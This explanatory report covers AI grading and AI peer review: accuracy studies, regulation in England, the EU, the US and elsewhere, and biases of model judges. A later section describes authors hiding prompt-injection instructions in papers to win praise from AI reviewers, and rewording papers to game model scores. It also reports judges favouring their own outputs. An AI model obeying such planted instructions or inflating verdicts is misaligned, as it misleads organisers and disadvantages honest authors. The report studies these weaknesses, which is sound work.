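*Marking consistency metrics*, a report for Ofqual by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, estimates how often students in the 2017 exams would get the "definitive" grade, the one they would get if senior examiners had set every mark. The estimates are based on 16.4 million marking records, nearly all from the "seed" answers that exam boards mix into examiners' work. The chance of getting the definitive grade ranged from 96% for a mathematics qualification to 52% for one in English language and literature. In every subject, at least 95% of students would get that grade or one next to it.

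The 52% is not directly comparable with the similar OpRaise result. A grade for a whole qualification combines marks from many questions, so some errors cancel out. The number and width of the grades also differ.

Correlations between two human markers of the same university work are a closer benchmark. Corsi and colleagues cite a study of British psychology degrees in which these correlations ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory courses. Their combined models had a rank correlation with human marks of 0.68 at Cambridge, 0.48 at Nottingham and 0.39 at Manchester Metropolitan. The Cambridge figure is well within the human range, the Nottingham figure is at the bottom of it, and the Manchester Metropolitan figure is below it.

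Unreliable human marks also limit how closely a model's marks can correlate with them. If two examiners' marks correlate at *r* and their errors are independent, even a perfect marker's marks would correlate with one examiner's at only √*r*. With *r* at 0.47, that limit is 0.69. The models at Cambridge could therefore be close to perfect or fairly mediocre, depending on how consistent the examiners were. The study can't show which, because each essay had only one final human mark.

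The physics essays are an extreme case, with an average rank correlation of 0.05 between pairs of the five human markers. The models' correlations with the average human mark were also close to zero, but this does not prove that they cannot judge essays, because the experts' marks gave them no stable order to match. The low correlations may be due more to the assessment than to the models.

A model that disagrees with examiners as often as they disagree with each other is not necessarily a fair replacement, because its errors may affect some students more than others. Two examiners may disagree about any student, but in the OpRaise study the models made their largest errors on the best and worst essays.

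### Short answers and clear mark schemes

Models grade most accurately when a question has a definite answer. Yeadon and colleagues had five models mark answers to 1,151 physics questions from GCSEs, A levels and textbooks, most of them worth one or two marks. With the official solution in the prompt, the models' average errors were between 6.5% and 11.2% of the available marks. Individual human markers differed from the majority verdict of three markers by 5.1%, but this understates their error because each marker's own vote counted towards the majority. The models' rank correlations with the human marks were between 0.82 and 0.89.

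The models also did well on scientific plots, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.91. The correlations fell to between 0.61 and 0.69 on longer university exam questions, which the models graded without a reference solution. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026), a separate study of questions tied to a syllabus, found a concordance (a measure closely related to QWK) of 0.81 between GPT-5 and a human marker.

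The physics results on exam-style questions may overstate how accurately models grade real exams. Older AI models had written the answers, so the markers did not have to deal with students' handwriting or unusual methods.

Without a solution to check against, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that people had given zero, usually because a wrong number looked plausible. With the solution, this happened only twice, but the number of answers that people gave full marks and every model gave zero rose from 9 to 12. The models tended to reject correct answers that were rounded or worded differently from the solution. In one case, the student answered 9.361 yards and the solution gave 9.4.

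When the models were deliberately given a wrong solution, their errors rose to between 22% and 38% of the available marks. If a mark scheme contained a misprint, a model could therefore mark down every student who got the question right, whereas some human examiners would probably notice the mistake.

### Differences between subjects and students

Li and colleagues reviewed 65 studies of essay marking by language models, published up to August 2025. Reported agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. The reviewers did not average these values because the studies measured agreement in such different ways. Most of the models are now out of date. The studies also provide little evidence about differences between subjects, because 55 of them tested writing in language classes and only seven tested knowledge of a subject such as physics.

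Models sometimes grade essays poorly, but *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) cites research on nationwide school-leaving essays in which models agreed with people about as well as human panels did. The physics results suggest that how clearly a task defines a good answer may matter more than the subject.

Some evidence suggests that the marks language models give differ by the writer's first language. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, tested an open model on 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The writers had 11 different first languages, and the test's own markers had put each essay in a low, medium or high band. Within every band, the model gave higher scores to writers whose first language was European than to those whose first language was East Asian.

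This could be bias, but the bands are wide. If the European-language writers in the middle band were mostly near the top of it, a fair marker would also give them higher scores. Researchers would need finer human marks to separate the two explanations. The result also comes from one model, which Gayed had trained further on 480 essays, so it may not apply to the commercial models that universities use.

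Corsi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models' scores varied with the writer's gender, race or first language. The scores varied most when the model could correctly guess these traits from the text. Their own finding about sentence complexity suggests one possible cause, since people writing in a second language may use simpler sentences to make the same argument. But they did not compare groups of students, and evidence about first language doesn't show how a model would treat a native speaker who writes in a dialect.

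## The law and regulation of automated grading

Most rules on automated grading depend on what a person did before the mark became final, and they differ in how much that person has to do. Evidence that a model marks accurately is therefore not enough to show that an institution may rely on it.

### England's ban on AI as sole marker

Ofqual wrote to all awarding organisations, including exam boards, in September 2023 to confirm that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. The rules define an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking" by judging work against set criteria. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*, a notice from one awarding organisation, says the ban also covers work marked by schools and colleges.

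In a policy paper the following spring, Ofqual (2024) added that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make marking unfair. It took a precautionary approach because results affect people's opportunities and awarding organisations issue about 11 million certificates a year. The ban does not cover programs that follow a marking table set by experts and cannot adapt beyond it, because Ofqual does not count them as AI.

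Better evidence could resolve the worries about bias and inaccuracy, but Ofqual's definition of an assessor would still require a person. To permit AI as a sole marker, Ofqual would have to change that definition as well as accept the evidence.

Ofqual, the regulator, restated its position in January 2026. *Using AI in marking* (2026) describes AI as "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking" but promising for checking human markers and training new ones. It also argues that students work for years expecting trained examiners to judge them, and that they cannot properly challenge a mark if the reasons for it are unreliable.

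The working paper published that day sets out what evidence an exam board would need. Williamson argues that, beyond agreement with human marks, the board would have to show that the system measures the right qualities in that qualification, with its own students and types of question. This is expensive in England because boards rarely reuse questions or try them out beforehand. Some researchers recommend that people first mark a sample of answers to every new question, which would use up part of the saving from automation.

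Williamson also considers the objection that regulators hold AI to a double standard, since nobody can see an examiner's reasoning either. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure answers that institutions have procedures to limit individual judges' errors and biases. Exam boards do this through training, practice scripts and monitoring. Maclure's answer is convincing for a model that works alone, but less so for one that a board tests and monitors as closely as it does its examiners.

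The 2024 policy bans AI as the "sole" marker, while the working paper describes AI as non-compliant when it is the "sole or primary" marker. The difference matters when a model gives the first mark and a person checks it. Williamson lists several arrangements, from people re-marking every answer to experts only monitoring the statistics, but does not settle how much human involvement is enough.

### The July 2026 update

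On 16 July 2026 Ofqual replaced the 2024 policy paper. In the new introduction, Ofqual gives more weight to efficiency, productivity and economic growth, and promises to keep its rules proportionate. The Business and Trade Secretary has joined the two ministers who requested the original paper. The five objectives are unchanged: fairness for students, valid qualifications, security, public confidence and innovation.

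The new paper treats awarding organisations' use of AI and students' use of it separately, but the announcement reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice for teachers of deaf children, says the "regulatory approach remains the same", so the ban on sole marking by AI stands. RM's *The implications of Ofqual's AI policy update for digital assessment*, a blog post from a company that is adding AI marking to its exam software, says some other countries want to move faster than Ofqual's requirements seem to allow.

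The e-Assessment Association, a professional body whose members include technology providers, also wants England to move faster. Its paper *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* argues that human markers get tired and drift from the standard, so AI should be judged on whether it makes the whole process fairer and more consistent, rather than on whether it is perfect. The paper describes a project in which AI marks agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time across tens of thousands of responses. The system sent responses to a person when its confidence was low.

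The comparison with real human marking is fair, but the example does not fit English rules easily, because if nobody looked at the high-confidence responses, the AI was their sole marker. Williamson also warns that a model's confidence does not necessarily match its accuracy, so the responses sent to human reviewers may not be the ones that most need review. The 91% is also hard to interpret because the association does not describe the questions.

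### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to risk. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes, decide admissions or detect cheating in tests. A model that suggests essay marks counts as high-risk even if a teacher decides the final mark, because the list classifies systems by their intended purpose.

The Act's high-risk rules exempt systems that do not materially influence a decision. One example in the Act's introductory text is software that checks, after a teacher has finished grading, whether any marks depart from that teacher's usual pattern. A model that only checks human marks may therefore be exempt, but a model used as a second marker, whose mark counts, would not be. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, and a regulator could well decide that evaluating a student's performance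 is profiling.

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops or supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

| Duty | Provider, such as a software company | Deployer, such as a university |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Identify, test for and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use, if it is a public body or provides a public service |
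| Logs | Build the system to record events automatically | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that a person can understand its limits and override it | Assign the task to people with the training and authority to do it |
| Explanation | Supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and limits | Tell students that it is using the system and, if a decision seriously affects them, explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

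A university that grades with an ordinary chatbot could have the duties of both a provider and a deployer under the EU AI Act. Under the Act, anyone who puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use becomes its provider. A department that adopts a chatbot to grade finals might then have to produce the technical documentation for a system it did not build.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The amendments entered into force on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the listed uses, which include education. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) says the Act takes full effect in 2028,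 which is the date for AI in regulated products.

The delay covers the chapter with the main duties on providers and deployers. The student's right to an explanation is in a different chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems are also postponed. Students therefore probably cannot use this right before December 2027 either.

### Automated decisions under data-protection law

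Students in the EU already have some protection under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a candidate's written exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data. The case came from Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam and wanted to see his script.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A mark that denies someone a degree probably meets that test, but a mark on a weekly quiz probably doesn't. An institution may still make decisions covered by Article 22 if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents, but it must provide safeguards. Where it relies on a contract or consent, these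 include the chance to involve a human and contest the decision.

Under guidelines that European data-protection authorities endorsed in 2018, an institution cannot avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having someone click "approve" on every mark. Human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must consider the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after software flagged them for fraud. The court was not persuaded that the company's human review was much more than symbolic.

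The Court of Justice went further that December in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated how likely people were to repay loans, and banks decided whether to lend. The agency argued that it only supplied a score. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have been accountable for the automated step, because the agency did not make the lending decision and the bank could not explain the score.

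The same reasoning could apply to a suggested mark. In the SCHUFA case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. A court could check a university's records for a similar pattern by comparing the marks a model suggested with those lecturers awarded. If lecturers accepted 99% of the suggested marks unchanged, the university would struggle to show that the suggestions were only advice. The figure would not be conclusive, since careful lecturers would also accept most of an accurate model's marks.

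An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had actually used her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might help. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or data-protection authority must weigh that claim against the person's rights.

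A language model's fluent justification for a mark may not satisfy this test. According to research cited by Williamson, the reasons GPT-4 gives for its ratings may not reflect how it produced them. A university could instead have the model mark altered versions of the essay. If adding a missing counterargument raised the mark from 58 to 64 in repeated runs, the student would have evidence that the omission had lowered the mark.

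The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed its limits on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation may make most significant decisions automatically if it informs people and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". An English exam board that fully automated its marking could therefore comply with data-protection law but still break Ofqual's rules.

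### State tests and state laws in the United States

American states have allowed far more automated grading than England has. Since December 2023, Texas has used an automated engine to score written answers in its state tests, known as STAAR. The engine was trained on several thousand answers scored by people, so it is narrower than a chatbot working from a prompt. The state planned for people to rescore about a quarter of the answers, including those the engine scored with low confidence, while the engine alone would score most of the rest.

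Massachusetts uses AI to score essays in its state tests, and people rescore about a tenth of them. In 2025 its contractor's system gave wrong scores to roughly 1,400 essays. The rescoring did not catch the problem before preliminary results reached schools, and the state corrected the scores after teachers in Lowell noticed that some made no sense.

No general federal law requires a human to decide a mark. Federal law requires state tests to be valid and reliable, but a state can try to show that a test scored by an automated system meets this requirement, as it would for a test scored by humans.

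Some states have passed laws on automated systems that make "consequential" decisions about people. Colorado's 2024 law was the first broad one and covered decisions about access to education. It applied when an AI system was a substantial factor in a decision, so a human signature would not have been enough to avoid it. The legislature postponed the law to June 2026 and then began replacing it with a narrower one, so colleges there need to check which version is in force.

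California's privacy regulations have a more exact test for human involvement. It counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules on automated decisions cover admissions, expulsions and credentials such as degrees, and businesses must comply with them from January 2027. But the regulations apply to larger for-profit businesses, which excludes public universities and most private non-profit ones. They also may not cover the mark on a single essay unless it decides whether the student gets the credential.

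### South Korea and Australia

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, treats AI used to evaluate pupils in nursery, primary and secondary education as "high-impact". Organisations that offer such systems must manage the risks, be able to explain results, arrange human supervision and keep records. The Act does not list university grading as high-impact, so a Korean school has clearer obligations than a Korean university using the same software.

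Australia's school test authority had planned to use software to help mark the writing task in NAPLAN, the national school tests. Education ministers rejected the plan in early 2018 after teachers objected, and people still mark the writing. From 10 December 2026, an amendment to the Privacy Act will require organisations covered by the Act to disclose in their privacy policies when a computer program makes a decision that significantly affects people, or does something "substantially and directly related" to making one. Most public universities come under state privacy laws instead.

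### What universities tell lecturers

Ofqual does not regulate degrees, so its ban on using AI as the sole marker does not bind English universities, which set their own rules. Some forbid lecturers from putting students' work into tools the university has not approved, and some let a model help with feedback but not with marking.

University working groups usually settle on a "human in the loop", according to Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026). A model marks the work first, and an academic checks the result and signs it off. Such a policy identifies who is responsible but may not specify what the check involves, in which case a lecturer could comply without reading the essay.

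Jim Dickinson argues that universities are overlooking a legal risk. Under the Higher Education Act 2004, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which handles student complaints in England and Wales, cannot consider matters of academic judgement, so a student can't ask it to decide that an essay deserved 68 instead of 62. But the adjudicator defines academic judgement as a judgement for which an academic expert's opinion is essential, and a decision doesn't qualify merely because an academic made it. The adjudicator can examine who or what decided the mark, because that is a question of fact.

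In one of the adjudicator's published cases, an MBA student complained that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The university denied it, and the adjudicator reasonably gave more weight to the marker's account than to the result of an AI-text detector. A marker cannot give the same account if the university's own procedure begins with a model's mark.

### The ten-second look

Suppose a lecturer has 80 essays of 2,000 words each to grade, and a model suggests a mark of 62 for one of them. The mark will count towards the student's degree. The lecturer looks at the mark and the opening lines for ten seconds, then clicks "accept". At an ordinary reading speed, ten seconds is enough to read about 40 words, or 2% of the essay.

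| Rules | Is this human judgement? |
|---|---|
| Ofqual | The rules do not cover degrees. For a GCSE or A level, probably not, because an assessor must make a judgement and not only approve one. Ofqual has set no minimum for the check. |
| Academic judgement in England and Wales | Probably not, because no expert formed a view of the essay. |
| UK data-protection law | Probably not, because the involvement was hardly meaningful. The university may still use the mark if it provides the safeguards. |
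| EU data-protection law | Almost certainly not. The lecturer did not consider the relevant data and drew strongly on the model's score. |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The system is high-risk whether or not the lecturer exercised judgement. The look would be poor evidence of effective oversight. |
| California's privacy regulations | No, if the mark decides a credential at a business they cover, because the lecturer did not analyse the other relevant information. |
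| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The Act does not list university grading. In a school, the system would count as high-impact even with a careful teacher. |
| Australia's Privacy Act | The duty to disclose does not depend on the answer, since a suggested mark can be closely related to the decision. |

At an American public university outside these state laws, the student would have to rely mainly on the university's own rules and the constitutional guarantee of due process. Courts rarely overturn academic decisions, but in *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985) the Supreme Court left room for them to intervene when those responsible "did not actually exercise professional judgment". The student could argue that accepting a mark without reading the essay fits that description. The case would still be difficult, because the student would first have to show that the mark affected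 an interest the Constitution protects.

The answer changes if the lecturer had read the essay the day before and privately settled on 62. The mark would then be the lecturer's own under all of these rules, even if they spent only ten seconds confirming that the model agreed. The time spent on the approval screen is therefore only evidence of who decided the mark. Writing down a mark before seeing the model's is much better evidence, whereas only clicking "accept" leaves the same record whether or not the lecturer read the essay.

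## Systematic errors of model judges and how they are exploited

Human reviewers often disagree. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) reports that at NeurIPS 2021, a second, independent committee reached a different decision on 23% of papers, and about half of the accepted list changed. These figures are consistent if a conference accepts about a quarter of its submissions, because two committees that each accept 25 of 100 papers and disagree on 23 would each reject 11 or 12 of the papers the other accepted.

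Inconsistency among human reviewers is unfair to authors but hard for them to exploit. A reviewer who favors long papers handles perhaps five papers, and authors don't know in advance who will review theirs. If one model judges every paper, an author with access to it can test drafts on it before submitting.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) contrasts distributed human error with centralised AI error. A trick that sways one human reviewer may not sway the next, but it can work on several models because even different models tend to share mistakes if their training data is similar.

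### What model judges overrate

The evidence on whether model judges prefer longer responses is contradictory. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a test with pairs of responses in which the longer one added only padding. On a scale where 0 means no preference, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred the padded response (0.44 and 0.40). GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one (−0.12). When the longer response was more complete, all five models tested usually chose it, as they should.

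*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a length bias close to zero in all 21 judges tested on a set of chatbot answers, but warns against assuming the same for other tasks. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) compares judges from 2024 and 2026 and still finds a length bias in all five of the newer ones. The result seems to depend on the model and how researchers measure the bias, so a university can't assume that a newer model will ignore padding in essays.

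The best-known error used to be position bias, where a model comparing two answers often favoured one because of where it appeared. This matters for systems that grade essays by comparing them in pairs. In the same comparison, the bias had almost disappeared from the 2026 judges, and a school can guard against what remains by showing the model each pair in both orders.

Confident writing still sways newer judges. *Style over Substance?* (2026) tested six model reviewers on versions of 504 ICLR 2026 papers rewritten in different styles. Five of the models scored confident versions significantly higher than hedged ones among both accepted and rejected papers, while Gemini 3.5 Flash did so only among accepted papers. More proficient English hardly changed the scores, although the models commented somewhat more favourably on the presentation of some papers.

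That is reassuring for people writing in a second language but bad for careful authors. A researcher who writes that a treatment "may help some patients" could score lower than one who claims from the same data that it works. An answer's emotional tone and appeals to authority also influenced the 2026 judges in the earlier comparison.

### Favouring their own text

A model that ranks its own answer first may simply have written the best answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) separates quality from favouritism. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. The researchers compared the rank each answer received from the model that wrote it with its average rank from the other seven. A good answer should rank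 highly with every judge, so its quality cancels out of the comparison.

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias remained when the grading criteria were removed. It also appeared when the models were not shown who had written each answer, and revealing this weakened it slightly. One possible explanation is that a model's own writing is likely to be easy for it to predict. In earlier research cited by Ansari and colleagues, model judges gave higher ratings than people did to text that was easy for the models to predict.

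These were medical answers, and the bias was only about half as large when the same models judged simulated consultations with patients. There is some evidence of a similar effect with research papers. In a simulation in *LLM-REVal* (2025), model reviewers accepted 78% of papers written by a model and 49% of those written by people. The difference doesn't prove bias, because the model-written papers could have been better. But if the effect extends to coursework, a student who drafts an essay with the model that marks it could gain an advantage over one who writes alone.

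### Famous institutions

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether an author's name and university affect a model's verdict. They took ten papers from *PNAS* and replaced the real authors with each of 40 invented names in turn. Each name appeared with two famous universities, Harvard and Stanford, and two much less prestigious ones nearby. GPT-4o-mini, acting as editor and reviewer, judged every combination 50 times on each of five questions. Including a small set of anonymous controls, this produced 402,500 responses.

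Papers from the less prestigious universities received lower quality scores in every field, even though the text was identical. The effects on recommendations to reject were smaller, and most were not significant under stricter statistical tests. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so the size of the effect may differ in current models.

Some models cite the institution as a reason for their judgment. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) quotes a review by Gemini that suggested an affiliation with the University of Lagos might indicate limited resources, and another review that called an affiliation with Carnegie Mellon "a good sign".

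Hiding authors' names from reviewers should remove most of this bias. The main AI conferences do this, but many journals and funders do not. It may also work less well on a model than an editor expects. Before Howell and colleagues altered the titles and abstracts, GPT-4o-mini could identify who had really written six of the ten papers without internet access, because earlier versions or press coverage had entered its training data.

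### Raising a score without improving the research

The two main findings of Baumann and colleagues are that feedback from AI peer review varies too little and that people can trick it into raising scores. Science News reported both in July 2026 in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*.

The second finding comes from an experiment in which GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4 rewrote 60 randomly chosen papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The rewriting added no experiments, and no person checked it. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then reviewed both versions. Across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriter and reviewer, the rewritten papers scored an average of 0.45 points higher on a ten-point scale. As reviewers, the GPT models generally raised their scores more than Claude did.

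In the test by Fichtl and colleagues, GPT-5's average scores for accepted and rejected ICLR papers were only 0.87 points apart. This suggests that a 0.45-point rise from a rewrite could make up about half the difference between a typical rejected paper and a typical accepted one, though the comparison is rough because the models and prompts differ.

Baumann and colleagues found that the changes to the rewritten papers were mostly stylistic, and that the more substantial additions were mainly interpretations that the experiments did not support. They accept that AI can improve a paper's readability, so the rewritten papers may have deserved slightly higher scores. One of their four sets of instructions told the rewriting model to manipulate the reviewer, so the average does not describe ordinary polishing alone.

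Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, altered much less of each paper, rewording about 3.5% of the text and leaving the experiments, analyses and conclusions unchanged. Their main test used 80 rejected conference submissions, half written by people and half by AI. A model reviewed each paper eight times before the rewording and eight times after.

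For about 38% of papers, at least one rewording raised the rating by more than chance could easily explain. Among those papers, the average rise was 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. The average across all papers must be lower, since these figures exclude papers for which no rewording clearly worked. But an author needs only one version that works. Rewordings developed against one model also raised scores from other models, so an author would not necessarily need to know which model a conference uses.

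### Fabricated papers

The studies of rewriting used papers that described real or at least attempted research, but *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested model reviewers on papers with no research behind them. GPT-5 invented the data and wrote the papers, using several kinds of misleading presentation. Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then reviewed them, and the researchers averaged the scores.

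Models tend to give high scores, so the researchers first ran the same model reviewers on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025 to set two acceptance thresholds. The stricter threshold, a score of 7, produced an acceptance rate closest to the conference's real rate of about 32%. At the looser threshold, 6.67, a real paper had at least an even chance of having been accepted by the human organisers.

Between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers passed the stricter threshold, and between 49% and 82% passed the looser one, depending on the kind of deception. Even the least successful kind did about as well as real submissions to the conference.

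At least one of the three reviewer models raised an integrity concern in 31% to 52% of the papers, and nearly all of these warnings came from o3. But o3 gave acceptance-level scores to between a quarter and a half of the papers it flagged, so an area chair who looked only at the scores would miss those concerns.

Jiang and colleagues then told the models to check for fabrication as part of the review. On a mixture of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, the share that drew a warning rose from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. The best detector, o3, was correct in 67% of its verdicts. It caught 82% of the fabricated papers but also flagged 45% of the real ones. The other two models did no better than guessing.

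All three reviewers are now old models, and newer ones may do better. No human reviewers took the test, and they might also have missed internally consistent fabrications. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a test of how well audits could find hidden flaws in AI-produced research. The verdicts were correct 53.7% of the time with only the manuscript, hardly better than guessing, and 81.5% of the time with records of how the work was done. Part of the problem is therefore that a manuscript doesn't contain enough evidence, which a better reviewer could not fix. But when a reviewer gives a paper a high score despite serious doubts, the reviewer is at fault.

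### Essay-scoring programs and fluent nonsense

Automated judges could be exploited long before language models. In the 1960s, the American researcher Ellis Page built a program that predicted human marks from features a computer could count, such as an essay's length and punctuation. These features tend to accompany good writing, but a student can produce them without writing well.

For a study published in 2001, researchers at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs several large American exams, invited experts to write essays that e-rater, the ETS grading program, would score incorrectly. One expert wrote a few paragraphs and repeated them 37 times, and e-rater gave the result the top mark.

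In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a group of students built a program that turned up to three keywords into an essay of grammatical nonsense. A commercial scoring program gave one of these essays, on privacy, 5.4 out of 6. ETS researchers later developed a way to flag essays from Perelman's generator, but this did not make the scoring features a better measure of a student's argument.

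A modern language model would probably recognise Perelman's essays as nonsense, because it processes far more of a text's meaning than those programs did. But it can still make the same kind of mistake. Ansari and colleagues describe an experiment in which some model judges gave high scores to long medical answers paired with unrelated questions.

### Hidden instructions and the conferences' response

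Some authors have put hidden instructions in their papers instead of rewording the text that everyone reads. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported in July 2025 that it had found them in 17 preprints by authors from 14 institutions in eight countries. The separate audit mentioned earlier counted 18 papers that month. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) notes that papers at ICML 2025, a major conference, also contained them.

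The authors who spoke to Nikkei disagreed about whether this was wrong. A professor at Waseda University in Tokyo defended it as a measure against lazy reviewers who use AI where the rules forbid it. A co-author at KAIST, a South Korean university, called it inappropriate and said they would withdraw the paper.

The Waseda defence has some merit, because reviewers do break bans on using language models and authors have few ways to find out. But an instruction to praise the paper benefits its author whenever a model obeys it, even if the reviewer is never caught. Exposing the reviewer does not require influencing the verdict, and ICML's organisers later used hidden text only to detect reviewers who broke the rules.

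The organisers of ICML 2025 called it misconduct to seek good reviews through prompt injection. They compared it to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is wrong even though the reviewer should refuse it. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* now forbids any attempt at prompt injection, and the organisers may reject every submission by the authors involved, whether or not all of them knew. They also keep a list of people who break the ethics rules and may share it with other conferences and journals on request.

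Punishing co-authors who did not know about the concealed text is harsh, particularly when it affects their unrelated papers. But without such a rule, a research group could blame its most junior member and keep the rest of its submissions. Although ICML already expects every co-author to approve the final version, someone reading it on screen would not see the text, so the organisers should use discretion.

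The test of 12 models showed that hidden instructions sway some models much more easily than others. Even if a conference's model resists one set of instructions, another set may still sway it. *When AI reviews science* (2026) warns that manipulation could also begin much earlier, with the model's training data.

A ban on hidden instructions is relatively easy to justify, because an honest author has no reason to include them and organisers can search for them. Rewriting a paper to get a higher score from a model is much harder to forbid, though its effect on the score may be similar. Baumann and colleagues point out that it breaks no current conference rule, and authors can openly say that they used AI to improve their writing. An organiser cannot tell an author who wanted clearer prose from one who wanted a higher score.

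If most authors rewrite their papers in this way, few of them gain an advantage, but papers may become more alike. In the same experiment, the rewritten papers were 6.5% more similar to each other than the originals were. Papers that present an idea in an unusual way could then be at a disadvantage, even if their authors have done nothing wrong.

### Why more model judges may not help

An obvious remedy is to use several models and accept a verdict only if they agree. How much this helps depends on whether they make mistakes on the same cases. If each of two judges errs with probability *p*, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the chance that both are wrong about the same case is

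*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the chance that both judges would err if their errors were independent, and the second is the extra chance from shared mistakes. Two judges who are each wrong 10% of the time would both be wrong in 1% of cases if their errors were independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, of cases. The second judge then repeats 55% of the first judge's mistakes, compared with 10% for an independent judge.

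*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the correlation between model judges' errors by having models choose the better of two answers when the right choice was already known. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The ratio is similar for two judges who each have an error rate of 8% and the same correlation. Both would be wrong in about 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent.

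A second formula converts a panel of *n* judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

As a panel grows, its effective number of independent judges approaches 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between the judges' errors. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand judges would provide no more information than two independent ones.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
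|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Those six and five small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Five small open models, each with two prompts | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Nine models from seven families, tested by Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |

The last row comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), and the others from Hossain and colleagues. Kohli had a panel of nine models decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one most often chosen by 100 people. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member was right 71.8% of the time. If the models had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time.

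Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong in about 9% of cases. Nine identical verdicts would look almost conclusive to a conference committee, and its chair might well stop reading.

Choosing models from different companies does not reliably prevent shared errors. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different companies shared their mistakes about as much as three Gemini models did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models.

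Adding weaker models to a panel makes the errors more independent but does not always make the panel more accurate. The panel of 11 had the most independent information, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models on their own. On a second set of questions, about safety, the larger panel did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. An institution would have to test its own combination on work with trusted marks.

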